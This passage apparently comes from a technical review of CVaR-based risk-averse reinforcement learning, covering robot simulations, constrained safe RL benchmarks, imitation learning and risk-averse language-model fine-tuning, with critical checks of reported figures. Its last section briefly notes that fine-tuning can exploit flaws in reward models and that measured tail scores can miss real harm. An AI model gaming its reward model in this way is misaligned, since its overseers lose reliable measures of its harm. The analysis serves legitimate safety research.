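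The split gives the agent feedback at every step. When a reward R arrives, the program multiplies R by the new value of g and adds the result to its estimate of f. In the problem with two coin flips and a target of 0, a first loss of 60 guarantees that the run will finish below the target, so g is 1 and the program adds the full loss. If a run is almost certain to finish above the target, g is near 0 and the reward barely changes the estimate.

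Kim and Min tested the method at α = 0.1 on two small problems whose best CVaR they could calculate. In the first, the agent receives a random reward that averages 1. It then has up to two chances to choose between a fixed reward that ends the episode and a random reward with a higher mean. The second problem is a grid of 80 squares where each move has a 0.3 probability of not going in the chosen direction. The reward is about 50 for reaching the goal, about −50 for hitting an obstacle, and −1 for any other move.

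| Problem | CVaR when maximising the mean | CVaR of the new method | Best possible CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The policy with the highest mean return in the decision tree averages 5.0. Kim and Min give histograms for the cautious agent but no mean return, so it is unclear how much mean return it gives up by being cautious. The agent achieved about nine tenths of the possible improvement in CVaR on the tree and about half on the grid. An earlier form of Q-learning for CVaR, which counts the shortfall only at the end, was less stable and settled on a worse policy in the tree.

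The improvement on the grid is only 2.5 points, equivalent to two or three moves, whereas the penalty for a collision is 50. Even under the best policy, the average result in the worst tenth of runs is slightly worse than a collision. Collisions probably make up most of this tail whatever the agent does, in which case having fewer of them would barely improve CVaR at α = 0.1. A reader concerned with safety would also want the collision rates.

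The method also did not overcome blindness to success. Kim and Min varied the starting target at random so that the agent would sometimes take more risks and find good routes. On the grid, agents trained from scratch failed to learn good routes with or without the varying target. The method succeeded only after training on episodes from an agent that maximised the mean return.

### When the cautious agent also has the better mean

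Moghimi and Ku tested larger problems with an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another learns their consequences. The method optimises static spectral risk measures, such as a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, by alternating between two steps. It first uses the distribution of returns from the start of the episode to construct a concave utility function, which for CVaR has a kink at the VaR. It then improves the policy for that utility, with the running total and the accumulated discount added to the state.

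They prove that, with exact updates, no round lowers the score. But their theorem guarantees only that the policy approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement, so the alternation, like return capping, could settle on a policy that isn't the best one.

One test simulates HIV treatment, where the agent sets the doses of two drugs over 1,000 days. Others use simulated running robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. The objective gave CVaR a weight of 0.6 in the HIV task (α = 0.1) and 0.8 for the robots (α = 0.2). Some agents learned by acting in the simulator and others only from a fixed record of earlier actions. The table compares TD3, a standard algorithm that maximises the mean, with Moghimi and Ku's cautious version of it. A random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100, and each figure is the average of five training runs.

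| Task | TD3 mean | TD3 CVaR | Cautious mean | Cautious CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 71.7 | 44.6 | 100.3 | 53.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 82.2 | 76.4 | 97.7 | 93.3 |
| Hopper | 100.1 | 95.3 | 101.2 | 99.1 |
| Walker2D | 82.3 | 67.0 | 97.2 | 93.6 |
| HIV, from records | 71.8 | 37.3 | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| HalfCheetah, from records | 52.8 | 43.2 | 52.8 | 38.6 |
| Hopper, from records | 68.3 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 43.4 |
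| Walker2D, from records | 86.3 | 69.8 | 88.7 | 81.9 |

In six of the eight rows, the cautious agent has a higher mean as well as a higher CVaR. TD3 is meant to maximize the mean, so in those rows it had not found the best policy for its own objective. The table therefore reflects how well the two programs learned more than the difference between the two criteria. The cautious agent also, unlike TD3, learns whole distributions and has a larger state, and either change could have helped.

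In the other two rows, training for CVaR produced a worse CVaR. Moghimi and Ku suggest that the program estimated the lowest quantiles from too few samples. The base algorithm matters too. On Walker2D, a different actor-critic method did slightly worse on both measures with the same objective than without it.

The experiments also include the method that applies the risk measure afresh in every state. Adding it to a distributional algorithm called DSAC raised both the mean and CVaR a little in the HIV task, but on Hopper it lowered the mean from 62.2 to 54.4 and CVaR from 52.9 to 46.6. A cleaner comparison used a simulated trading task, where two agents built on TD3 differed only in whether they applied the measure to the whole episode or at every step. The stepwise agent was more conservative and earned less on average when the objective was strongly risk-averse.

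### Policies that ignore the running total

In planning theory, a CVaR-optimal policy generally needs the running total, yet policies that depend only on the current state often do well. Tamar and colleagues used one for Tetris and got sensible play. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) cites several papers as evidence that such policies work in practice, but in one of them, Mead and colleagues added the running total to the state.

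The design of the tasks explains some of this success. In the guarded maze, the main decision is which path to take, and the agent makes it before it knows whether there is a guard. Once it has incurred the guard's penalty, heading for the target is still best, so knowing the running total would change few of its actions. In the betting game, the number of tokens is both the current state and the running total, so a policy based on the current state can already take the total into account.

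Kim and Min's decision tree is a better test. The best policy there takes the fixed reward at the first choice if the total so far is −0.2 or less, and at the second if it is 1.1 or less, so an agent must track the total to follow it. Because one option gives a fixed reward, the tree also violates an assumption in their proofs that no exact value of the remaining return has positive probability. Their agent still came close to the best CVaR.

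### Hazards written into the simulator

The researchers chose and programmed the hazards in these tasks. HalfCheetah, for example, loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step above a speed limit. An agent that slows down has learned to respond to a penalty it met many times in training. Such results are useful evidence that an algorithm can optimise CVaR, especially when the best possible score is known, but they do not show whether the agent would avoid a danger missing from the simulator.

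The size of the gains is not typical either, because Mead and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where the cautious policy differs greatly from the one with the highest mean, and Tamar and colleagues changed the scoring of Tetris to increase the difference. These choices make sense for comparing algorithms. But in a task where the safest policy is also the best on average, using CVaR would only make learning harder, because the algorithm would learn from fewer episodes.

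Moghimi and Ku's portfolio experiment is closer to use outside a simulator because it tests the agents on market data from a later period than the training data. The agents divide money between a US share fund, a gold fund and cash. They learned from the trading record of an agent trained to maximise returns, using prices from the first 80 per cent of the years 2005 to 2024. The test covered the remaining years, in episodes of about three months. All the learned policies below use the same method and differ only in the weight on CVaR, so here the price of caution can be read off:

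| Policy | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 on CVaR | 99.2 | 0.9 |
| Weight 0.2 | 97.7 | 3.6 |
| Weight 0.4 | 96.3 | 5.8 |
| Weight 0.6 | 94.3 | 11.7 |
| Weight 0.8 | 84.5 | 30.7 |
| Weight 1 | 87.4 | 33.2 |
| Equal split, no learning | 89.0 | 40.8 |

Raising the weight on CVaR from 0 to 0.6 lowered mean return by about 5 points and raised CVaR by about 11. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 lowered mean return by another 10 points and raised CVaR by another 19. With all the weight on CVaR, results varied widely between training runs, and the standard deviation of CVaR was about 41 points.

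Splitting the money equally between the three assets did better on both measures than the agent trained only for CVaR. Moghimi and Ku trace this to the trading record, which contained few diversified portfolios. Their method keeps the agent close to the behaviour in the record, so the agent had little chance of finding the safer strategy.

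## Simulation experiments with CVaR as a limit on cost

The agents in the last section optimised a single number, so every hazard had to appear in it as a penalty. When CVaR instead limits a separate cost C, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

highest expected return, subject to CVaR(C; α) ≤ d

Here CVaR is the average of the highest costs, and d is the limit on that average. The designer no longer has to decide how much return would offset a collision. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2026) study this version of the problem in *Conditional Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

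### Limits on the average, the probability and the tail

Besides limits on the average cost and on CVaR, engineers often use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of exceeding d. The table compares the three measures for four policies, with d = 5:

| Cost of an episode | Average | Chance of exceeding 5 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.02 | 2 | 2% | 20 |
| 10,000 with probability 0.02 | 200 | 2% | 2,000 |
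| 6 with probability 0.5 | 3 | 50% | 6 |
| Always 4 | 4 | 0% | 4 |

The first policy satisfies an average limit of 5 and a chance constraint of 10 per cent, but its CVaR is four times the limit. If the loss grows from 100 to 10,000, the policy violates the average limit but still satisfies the chance constraint, which is a limit on VaR. A policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint at the same α, because the VaR of a cost is never above its CVaR. The policy's cost therefore exceeds d in at most a fraction α of episodes.

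A designer could also tighten the average limit. When costs are never negative, CVaR is at most the average divided by α. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses this inequality to compare the two kinds of limit. An average limit of 0.5 therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 5 at α = 0.1, but it also rules out the policy that always costs 4, which has no disasters. Any average limit that excludes the first policy must be below 2, so it excludes the steady policy too. A CVaR limit of 5 excludes only the policies in the first three rows.

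### Turning the limit into a price

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed learning methods for both CVaR limits and chance constraints. Yinlam Chow was also the first author of the risk-level recursion that Hau and colleagues refuted, but these methods do not use it. They replace the limit with a price on tail cost and maximise

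E[return] − λ ( η + E[(C − η)⁺]/α − d )

The price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. The threshold η comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and should settle at the VaR. The basic algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Raise η if more than a fraction α of the episodes cost more than η, and lower it if fewer do.
3. Adjust the policy to increase the return minus λ/α times the excess of the cost over η.
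4. Raise λ if the estimated CVaR is above d, and lower it otherwise.

The threshold adapts fastest and the Lagrange multiplier slowest, so each quantity nearly settles before the slower ones change much. Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum under technical conditions. These include a maximum episode length and the existence of at least one policy that stays strictly below the limit.

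Suppose a robot can take a fast route, which has a return of 10 but a cost of 100 with probability 0.02, or a slow route, which has a return of 5 and no cost. If it takes the fast route with probability p, the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.1 is 20p. A limit of 5 therefore allows p = 0.25, which gives an expected return of 6.25. The Lagrange multiplier for this limit is λ = 0.25, because raising the limit by one unit would add 0.25 to the expected return. A robot that maximises expected return minus λ times the CVaR would always take the fast route if λ were below 0.25 and never take it if λ were above 0.25. Small changes in λ can therefore cause large changes in behaviour, which helps to explain why methods that adjust λ during training often oscillate.

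Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a buyer who has up to 20 periods to make a purchase. In each period the price doubles with probability 0.65 and halves otherwise, and waiting costs 0.1. The aim was to minimise the expected total cost, with a limit of 3 on either its CVaR at α = 0.05 or its 95th percentile:

| Method | Limit | Mean cost | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | None | 1.18 | 4.46 |
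| Policy gradient | CVaR | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Policy gradient | Chance constraint | 1.99 | 2.06 |
| Actor-critic | None | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic | CVaR | 1.34 | 2.21 |
| Actor-critic | Chance constraint | 1.82 | 4.01 |

In the last row, the chance constraint lowered the 95th percentile from 3.22 to 2.30, as intended. But the average of the worst 5 per cent rose from 3.33 to 4.01, so the buyer's bad outcomes were less frequent but more severe. The mean cost was also higher than under the CVaR limit, which suggests that this run ended with a poor policy.

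The policy gradient method with a CVaR limit produced a policy far more cautious than the limit required. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima and suggest mixing that policy with the one trained without the limit until the tail cost reaches 3. The tail cost of a random mixture is at least the weighted average of the two tail costs, so the policy trained without the limit could make up at most about 40 per cent of the mixture. The mean cost would still be at least 1.66, well above the 1.34 that the actor-critic method achieved with a tail cost below 3.

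Their second test, on choosing online advertisements, shows how easily the level of CVaR can get confused. The return is the discounted number of clicks a user makes over 15 visits, and the aim was to keep its CVaR above 0.12. One cautious policy had a mean return of 0.287 and a reported CVaR of 0.126. With a discount factor of 0.98, a single click is worth at least 0.75, so a mean of 0.287 implies that at least 60 per cent of users never clicked. The average over the worst 5 per cent of users must then be zero. The reported figures fit an average over the worst 95 per cent, in which case the limit would guard against relying on a few very active users but would not protect the worst-served ones.

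### When no price gives the right policy

Replacing a limit on CVaR with a penalty can give the wrong answer. Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the return but always incurs a cost of 100, and the limit on CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50. The limit allows the agent to take the shortcut in at most 5 per cent of episodes, which adds 0.05 to the expected return. The penalty method instead subtracts λ × (CVaR − 50) from the expected return. Once the agent takes the shortcut in 10 per cent of episodes, every episode in the worst tenth has a cost of 100, so further use does not raise CVaR. For any λ, the agent therefore does best by taking the shortcut either always or never. The lowest value that the penalty method can give, at λ = 0.01, is 0.5, ten times the most that any permitted policy achieves. The difference is called a duality gap.

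In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) avoid the duality gap by fixing the threshold first, then finding the Lagrange multiplier and the policy, and only afterwards searching for the best threshold. In the shortcut example, fixing the threshold η at 0 makes the tail cost 1,000 times the probability of taking the shortcut, with no ceiling. A multiplier of 0.001 then gives the correct value of 0.05. For a fixed threshold, the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP with altered rewards, and other researchers had already proved that ordinary constrained MDPs have no duality gap.

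The result requires that for every threshold in some range around the best one, at least one policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. If a neural network represents the policy, a small gap remains, proportional to the network's error in approximating the best policy. Lee and colleagues prove the result for all optimized certainty equivalents, and their method can use an existing reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO for the policy step.

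However, they apply CVaR to the rewards of single steps, pooled over the episode, rather than to the episode's total. Suppose every episode has 100 steps. Under one policy, each episode contains one unsafe step. Under another, one episode in a hundred is unsafe at every step. Ignoring discounting, the two policies have the same per-step CVaR at every α, but at α = 0.1 the CVaR of the episode's total cost is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. Like the long-run criterion for power grids, per-step CVaR does not distinguish isolated failures from clusters. Fixing the threshold first also appears to work for the CVaR of the total cost, if the state includes the cost so far.

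### Estimating the tail with a curve

A learning algorithm needs to estimate tail cost every few episodes, before it has seen many high-cost ones. One solution is to assume a shape for the cost distribution. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, assumes it is normal. Its critic learns the mean and variance of the cost, and CVaR is then the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations at α = 0.1, or 2.665 at α = 0.01.

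The approximation can err in both directions. The cost of 100 with probability 0.02 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 14:

| α | True CVaR | Bell-curve CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 26.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 39.3 |

With a limit of 50 at α = 0.01, a policy whose true tail cost is 100 would meet the limit under the bell curve. The bell curve therefore underestimates the tail cost when the designer asks for the most caution. A 2023 version of WCSAC replaced the bell curve with learned quantiles.

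Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the idea of a curve but fit it only to the expensive episodes. Their method, EVO, uses the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes how far outcomes exceed a high threshold in a wide range of distributions. The constraint is

average cost + margin ≤ d

where the margin is a high quantile of the fitted excess. EVO therefore limits an extreme quantile of the cost, a form of VaR, and not CVaR. In practice it imposes an average limit that becomes tighter as the tail grows.

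In tests on data from eight tasks, the Pareto curve fit the costs better than a bell curve did. But the theory behind the Pareto curve applies to thresholds far out in the tail, while EVO starts the tail at the average cost. To get more data, EVO also reuses episodes from earlier policies and multiplies each recorded cost by the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This corrects the average but not the tail, since a cost of 100 becomes 50 if the action is now half as likely, even though the new policy may never produce a cost of 50.

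Gao and colleagues' guarantee also covers less than the name suggests. They prove that the average cost stays within the limit after each update if the margin is larger than a bound on the error the update can introduce. They also bound the probability of exceeding the limit, but not how severe the excess can be.

### Results on a shared benchmark

Most of the recent methods were tested on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the "Goal" tasks, a small robot drives to a series of targets while avoiding hazards. In the "Circle" tasks, it gets more reward for circling fast but must stay within boundaries. In the velocity tasks, walking or swimming robots must move forward without breaking a speed limit. The usual limit is a total cost of 25 per episode.

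Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC, an algorithm that limits CVaR at α = 0.5. It sets the penalty weight λ from the costs of recent episodes, whereas WCSAC uses its critic's estimate, which may be too low early in training. The table gives average return, with average cost in brackets. TD3-Lag penalizes average cost, and WCSAC here is the 2023 version, also at α = 0.5.

| Task | TD3-Lag | WCSAC | SL-SAC |
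|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 1,613 (23.9) | 2,846 (10.6) | 3,104 (3.6) |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 2,707 (13.8) | 2,814 (0.0) | 2,828 (0.0) |
| Walker2d velocity | 2,873 (23.6) | 2,705 (29.1) | 3,004 (5.1) |
| Swimmer velocity | 21.2 (15.4) | 18.2 (16.3) | 13.1 (2.4) |
| Humanoid velocity | 5,405 (0.2) | 2,995 (7.2) | 5,184 (0.0) |
| Hopper velocity | 991 (36.2) | 1,040 (15.4) | 1,293 (12.5) |
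| Car Circle | 26.7 (15.1) | 17.0 (15.8) | 17.7 (8.9) |
| Car Goal | 21.6 (15.8) | 10.3 (6.8) | 22.2 (10.1) |
| Point Circle | 69.6 (4.0) | 36.4 (10.7) | 46.7 (19.2) |
| Point Goal | 22.8 (29.2) | 5.5 (3.2) | 11.0 (16.9) |

SL-SAC has a higher return and a lower cost than TD3-Lag in five tasks, and a lower return and a higher cost in Point Circle. In the other four tasks, both its return and its cost are lower. Much of this difference probably has little to do with CVaR, since WCSAC limits the same CVaR but has a return of only 2,995 on the Humanoid task, against 5,184 for SL-SAC. SL-SAC also uses more networks to estimate rewards and trains them differently, although it remained competitive when Keswani and colleagues reduced it to the same number of networks as the other methods.

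These are average costs, so little can be inferred from them about severe episodes. On the Hopper task, SL-SAC's cost had a reported spread of 23.4 around its average of 12.5. Results between 0 and 25 could have a spread of at most 12.5, so some results must have exceeded the limit of 25.

Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, report how often episodes stayed within the limit. Their method compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. If the difference is small, the next update improves the reward. If it is large, the update ignores the reward and only reduces cost. The main baseline, constrained policy optimization (CPO), limits the average cost. The table gives the share of episodes within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return of those episodes:

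| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
| Point Circle | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
| Car Goal | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| Car Circle | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

The amount of return lost to safety depends heavily on the task. SteinGate's return is 2 per cent below CPO's on Point Circle and 8 per cent below on Car Circle, but only about half of CPO's on the two Goal tasks, where the direct way to a target often leads through hazards. Chemingui and colleagues also state that SteinGate consistently achieves higher returns than Sauté and Simmer, two methods that add the remaining cost budget to the state, but their own figures contradict this for the Goal tasks. On Point Goal, Sauté's return was 14.3 and Simmer's was 12.3, though only 56 and 86 per cent of their episodes, respectively,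 stayed within the limit.

The two papers report different results for EVO. Gao and colleagues report returns comparable to CPO's, but in the table above EVO's return is less than a fifth of CPO's on both Goal tasks. Chemingui and colleagues say that EVO's published code left several settings unspecified, so they chose values after a limited search. The low returns may be due to those settings rather than the method. Gao and colleagues also ranked the algorithms by return divided by the rate of violations, and EVO came first in seven of eight tasks, but that ratio can't show how much return EVO lost.

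### A tail limit or a tighter average limit

A CVaR limit of 25 is stricter than an average limit of 25, because CVaR is never below the average, so comparing the two favours the CVaR limit on safety. At α = 0.5, any policy with an average cost of at most 12.5 meets a CVaR limit of 25. A fairer comparison would be between SL-SAC and the same algorithm with an average limit of 12.5. If both had similar returns and similar costs in their worst episodes, the CVaR limit would have no advantage over a lower average limit.

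Keswani and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of CVaR in an experiment that varies α between 0.2 and 1 within SL-SAC. Lower values of α gave lower average costs with similar returns. At α = 1, where the limit applies to the average cost, the cost was often near or above the limit. This is good evidence that, on the task they used, lowering α makes the agent safer on average with little loss of return. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of constraining the tail from that of a stricter limit.

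Gao and colleagues made a more direct comparison by replacing EVO's fitted tail with a constant quantile, which is close to tightening the limit on the average. The agent still met the limit but got a lower return. This result supports using a margin that adapts to the tail, but it depends on the constant chosen, since a large enough one will always reduce the return.

CPO does not represent methods that limit average cost well, because it often failed to keep even the average cost within its limit, as Gao and colleagues report for Point Goal. Part of the gap between CPO and the newer methods therefore comes from how well each enforces its limit, regardless of whether that limit is on average cost or CVaR.

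The benchmark also contains few of the events that CVaR was designed for. In the velocity tasks, each step above the speed limit costs 1, however fast the robot is moving. An episode is therefore severe only if the robot exceeds the limit for many steps, and a single step can never use up more than a small part of the budget. SteinGate also caps each episode's cost at 25 in its safety test, so an episode that costs 26 counts the same as one that costs 900, as it would under a chance constraint.

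Setting α = 0.5 also weakens the connection with rare disasters, because a CVaR limit at that level allows up to half of all episodes to exceed d. Keswani and colleagues derive a tighter bound on this fraction by assuming a shape for the tail of the cost distribution. For exponential tails, the bound is about 37 per cent of α, so about 18 per cent of episodes could still exceed d. On these results, tail-sensitive methods clearly reduce how often simulated robots exceed a cost budget. It is still unclear whether they reduce the worst harms more than a tighter, well-enforced limit on average cost would.

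### Violations during training

Chow and colleagues' convergence theorem describes the policy that learning converges to, not the agent's behaviour during learning. Their buyer learned from batches of 500,000 simulated episodes, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The multiplier λ starts to rise after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent learns about the limit by violating it.

EVO and SteinGate are also designed to be safe during training. In the velocity tasks, where the untrained policy already met the limit, Gao and colleagues report that EVO never violated it during training. They base this on the average cost at each stage, which can hide individual episodes with costs above 25. In the navigation tasks, the untrained policy was unsafe, so EVO first had to learn to bring costs within the permitted range.

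Training on Point Goal took 10 million steps, or about 10,000 episodes. In the last 2,000 episodes, SteinGate's success rate of 98.7 per cent means that about 26 went above the cost limit, compared with nearly 1,500 for CPO. Even 26 failures would be too many for a machine that can injure someone.

Small batches make rare failures especially hard to control. SteinGate evaluates each policy on 16 episodes in the Goal tasks. If a policy has a 2 per cent chance of a failure costing 100 in each episode, and otherwise costs 0, about 72 per cent of such batches contain no failure, and a method that estimates CVaR from the batch gets 0. If one failure occurs, the estimate at α = 0.1 jumps to 62.5, although the true value is 20. A penalty weight based on these estimates would fall most of the time and rise sharply after each failure. SL-SAC smooths these changes by using a longer window of recent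 episodes, but that window also includes episodes from older policies.

Keswani and colleagues also trained agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, where each collision or departure from the road adds 1 to the cost. They set the limit at 0.1 per episode. SL-SAC settled at a lower average cost than the other methods, but every method stayed above the limit through the end of training. The researchers attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

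## Experiments with learned rewards and language models

In the simulations described so far, designers wrote the rewards and costs. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the reward, so the agent has to infer it from examples or people's judgments. The inferred reward may be wrong, and a cautious agent can take this epistemic uncertainty into account as well as bad luck.

### Caution about which reward is right

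Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from demonstrations of a task. Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. For example, a robot might learn from recordings of people who never stepped on a red patch of floor. The patch may be dangerous, or the people may have had no reason to go there.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduces BROIL, a method that considers many candidate reward functions instead of one. BROIL samples reward functions according to how plausible they are given the demonstrations and calculates a policy's expected return under each. It then takes CVaR over those expected returns, so the worst outcomes are the reward functions under which the policy has the lowest expected return.

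Suppose crossing the patch returns 10 if it is ordinary floor and −30 if it is dangerous, while going round always returns 5. At α = 0.1, the choice depends on how many of the sampled reward functions treat the patch as dangerous:

| Share treating the patch as dangerous | Mean of crossing | CVaR of crossing | Worst case of crossing | Going round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 6 | −30 | 5 |
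| 10% | 6 | −30 | −30 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the mean crosses the patch in both cases, and a worst-case agent never crosses. The CVaR agent crosses when danger is a remote possibility and goes round when it is a serious one. Going round in the second case lowers its expected return by 1 point, but if the patch is dangerous, the agent scores 35 points more than it would have by crossing.

Brown and colleagues warn that looking only at the tail can also produce absurd behaviour, such as a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They therefore combine CVaR with the mean, using an adjustable weight. They report that BROIL achieved better expected return and robustness than earlier methods. (Their α runs the other way, so their typical values of 0.9 to 1 correspond to 0.1 to 0 here.)

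This version of CVaR is easier to optimise than static CVaR of the return. Under any one reward function, a policy's expected return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state. With a finite sample of reward functions, finding the best policy is a linear program, and the agent doesn't need to keep a running total of its rewards.

Randomising between policies can also raise CVaR here. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and one policy returns 10 under the first and 0 under the second, while another returns 0 under the first and 10 under the second. At α = 0.5 each policy has a CVaR of 0, but choosing between them with a coin toss gives an expected return of 5 under both reward functions, and so a CVaR of 5. Any single run still returns 10 or 0, so BROIL does not protect against an unlucky run.

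*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) lists possible sources for the candidate reward functions other than demonstrations, including earlier tasks, people's preferences between demonstrations, and a rough reward written by a designer.

### Training on the worst responses

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model.

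This procedure normally uses a single reward model, so it leaves out the uncertainty about rewards that BROIL measures. CVaR can still account for randomness in prompts and responses. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) train on the lowest-scoring part of each batch. To avoid blindness to success, they adapt Greenberg and colleagues' "soft risk" and start from a model that has already learned from positive examples.

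Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 and the larger, 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. They report that their method beat ordinary RLHF on average across all prompts, with the largest gains on the most negative or toxic ones. As with the simulated robots, the higher average suggests that the ordinary method fell short of its own objective, which is to maximize average reward.

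In one of their sample outputs, the prompt describes a film as awful and its plot as stupid. The risk-averse model's continuation describes the acting as fantastic, then moves to an unrelated remark about college. It scores 0.69, compared with −1.50 for ordinary RLHF. The classifier that supplies the reward measures only sentiment, so the score doesn't reflect that the continuation contradicts the prompt.

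The designer also has to decide which outcomes form the tail. Write G(x, Y) for the score of a random response Y to a prompt x, including the penalty for drift. The two options are

pooled tail: CVaR(G(x, Y); α), with both x and Y random

tail for each prompt: average over x of CVaR(G(x, Y); α), with only Y random inside the CVaR

They can rank models in opposite orders. At α = 0.1:

| Model | Mean | Pooled tail | Tail for each prompt, averaged |
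|---|---|---|---|
| Always scores −10 on a tenth of prompts and 10 on the rest | 8 | −10 | 8 |
| Scores −10 on a random 5% of responses to every prompt, otherwise 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled tail protects people whose questions the model consistently handles badly. Taking the tail for each prompt protects against an unlucky response, which matters if an attacker can repeat a prompt until a harmful answer appears. However, averaging those tails over prompts lets good results on easy prompts make up for constant failure on hard ones.

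### One model with an adjustable α

Chaudhary and colleagues' method needs a new training run for each α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input, so a user can change α after training. Each training step draws a prompt and one of five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, then samples 32 responses. A small network predicts the threshold η for that prompt and α, and the step updates the language model using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The method adds about 1 per cent to the smallest model's parameter count.

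Liu and colleagues define the tail separately for each prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues' formula pools prompts and responses, although Liu and colleagues attribute the per-prompt objective to them too. Differences between the two methods may therefore come partly from their different objectives.

The tests used Pythia models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks were film reviews, non-toxic continuations, and prompts covering 19 categories of harm. The table gives results for the smallest model when trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at a fixed α. Higher scores are better, and each figure averages the worst 20 or 80 per cent of 64 responses to each prompt:

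| Task | α in training | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding harm | 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Film reviews | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 0.9 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.086 |

On film reviews, caution raised the score on the worst fifth by 0.37 and lowered the broader average by 0.10, but on the other two tasks it improved both. The adjustable model roughly matched the better figure in each column when its α matched the tail being scored. For avoiding harm, it scored 8.54 on the worst 20 per cent and 9.19 on the worst 80 per cent. The untrained model, with an instruction about α added to its prompt, scored 0.98 and 1.63.

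However, some of these figures cannot be right as described. For the policy trained at α = 0.9, the reported average film-review score is 0.69 over the worst 60 per cent of responses and 0.89 over the worst 80 per cent. The responses in between would have to average 1.49, but the score is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

The results for larger models also follow an unlikely pattern. Liu and colleagues report 20 harm-avoidance scores for policies trained at a fixed α. All 20 are exactly 0.05 higher for the 2.8-billion-parameter model than for the smallest one, and the Llama scores are all 0.11 or 0.12 higher. One would expect separately trained models of such different sizes to differ less regularly. The results need replication before anyone uses them to estimate how much performance is lost through caution.

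One example illustrates the adjustment's intended effect. When someone asks how to make poison to kill their boss, the model refuses at every setting shown. At α = 0.2, it warns against the idea and suggests legal advice or a new job. At α = 0.8, it calls the idea illegal but adds that any attempt should take place under a licensed professional's supervision. The reward falls from 4.53 to −2.29.

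### Harm that the reward model misses

These methods improve the tail of the reward model's scores, which may differ from the tail of actual harm. A reward model learns mostly from responses that the language model often produces, so it has the least evidence about rare responses, and CVaR depends heavily on their scores.

Suppose 2 per cent of responses are harmful and deserve −50, while the rest deserve 10. The reward model recognises half of the harmful responses and gives the other half 10. At α = 0.05:

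| | True mean | Measured mean | True CVaR | Measured CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.8 | 9.4 | −14 | −2 |
| After removing the recognised harm | 9.4 | 10 | −2 | 10 |

The reward model's mistake adds 0.6 to the measured mean but 12 to the measured CVaR, which is 1/α times as much. Training still removes half of the harm. But it ends with a perfect measured score, and the remaining harmful responses never enter the measured tail, so lowering α further would change nothing. If the reward model makes the opposite mistake and gives very low scores to some unusual but harmless responses, CVaR training will concentrate on suppressing them.

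Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models are imperfect stand-ins for human judgment and that training can exploit the models' flaws. As a partial check, they had a separate language model, Gemma 4, rate the safety of the responses. Its ratings favored the adjustable model over most alternatives, but slightly favored policies trained separately for each α in most of the comparisons. The gains are therefore less likely to come only from quirks of the original reward models. However, a preference rate measures how often one model does better, not how bad its worst responses are. Liu and colleagues propose having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores. This would test the tail directly but would still miss harms too rare to appear in the sample.

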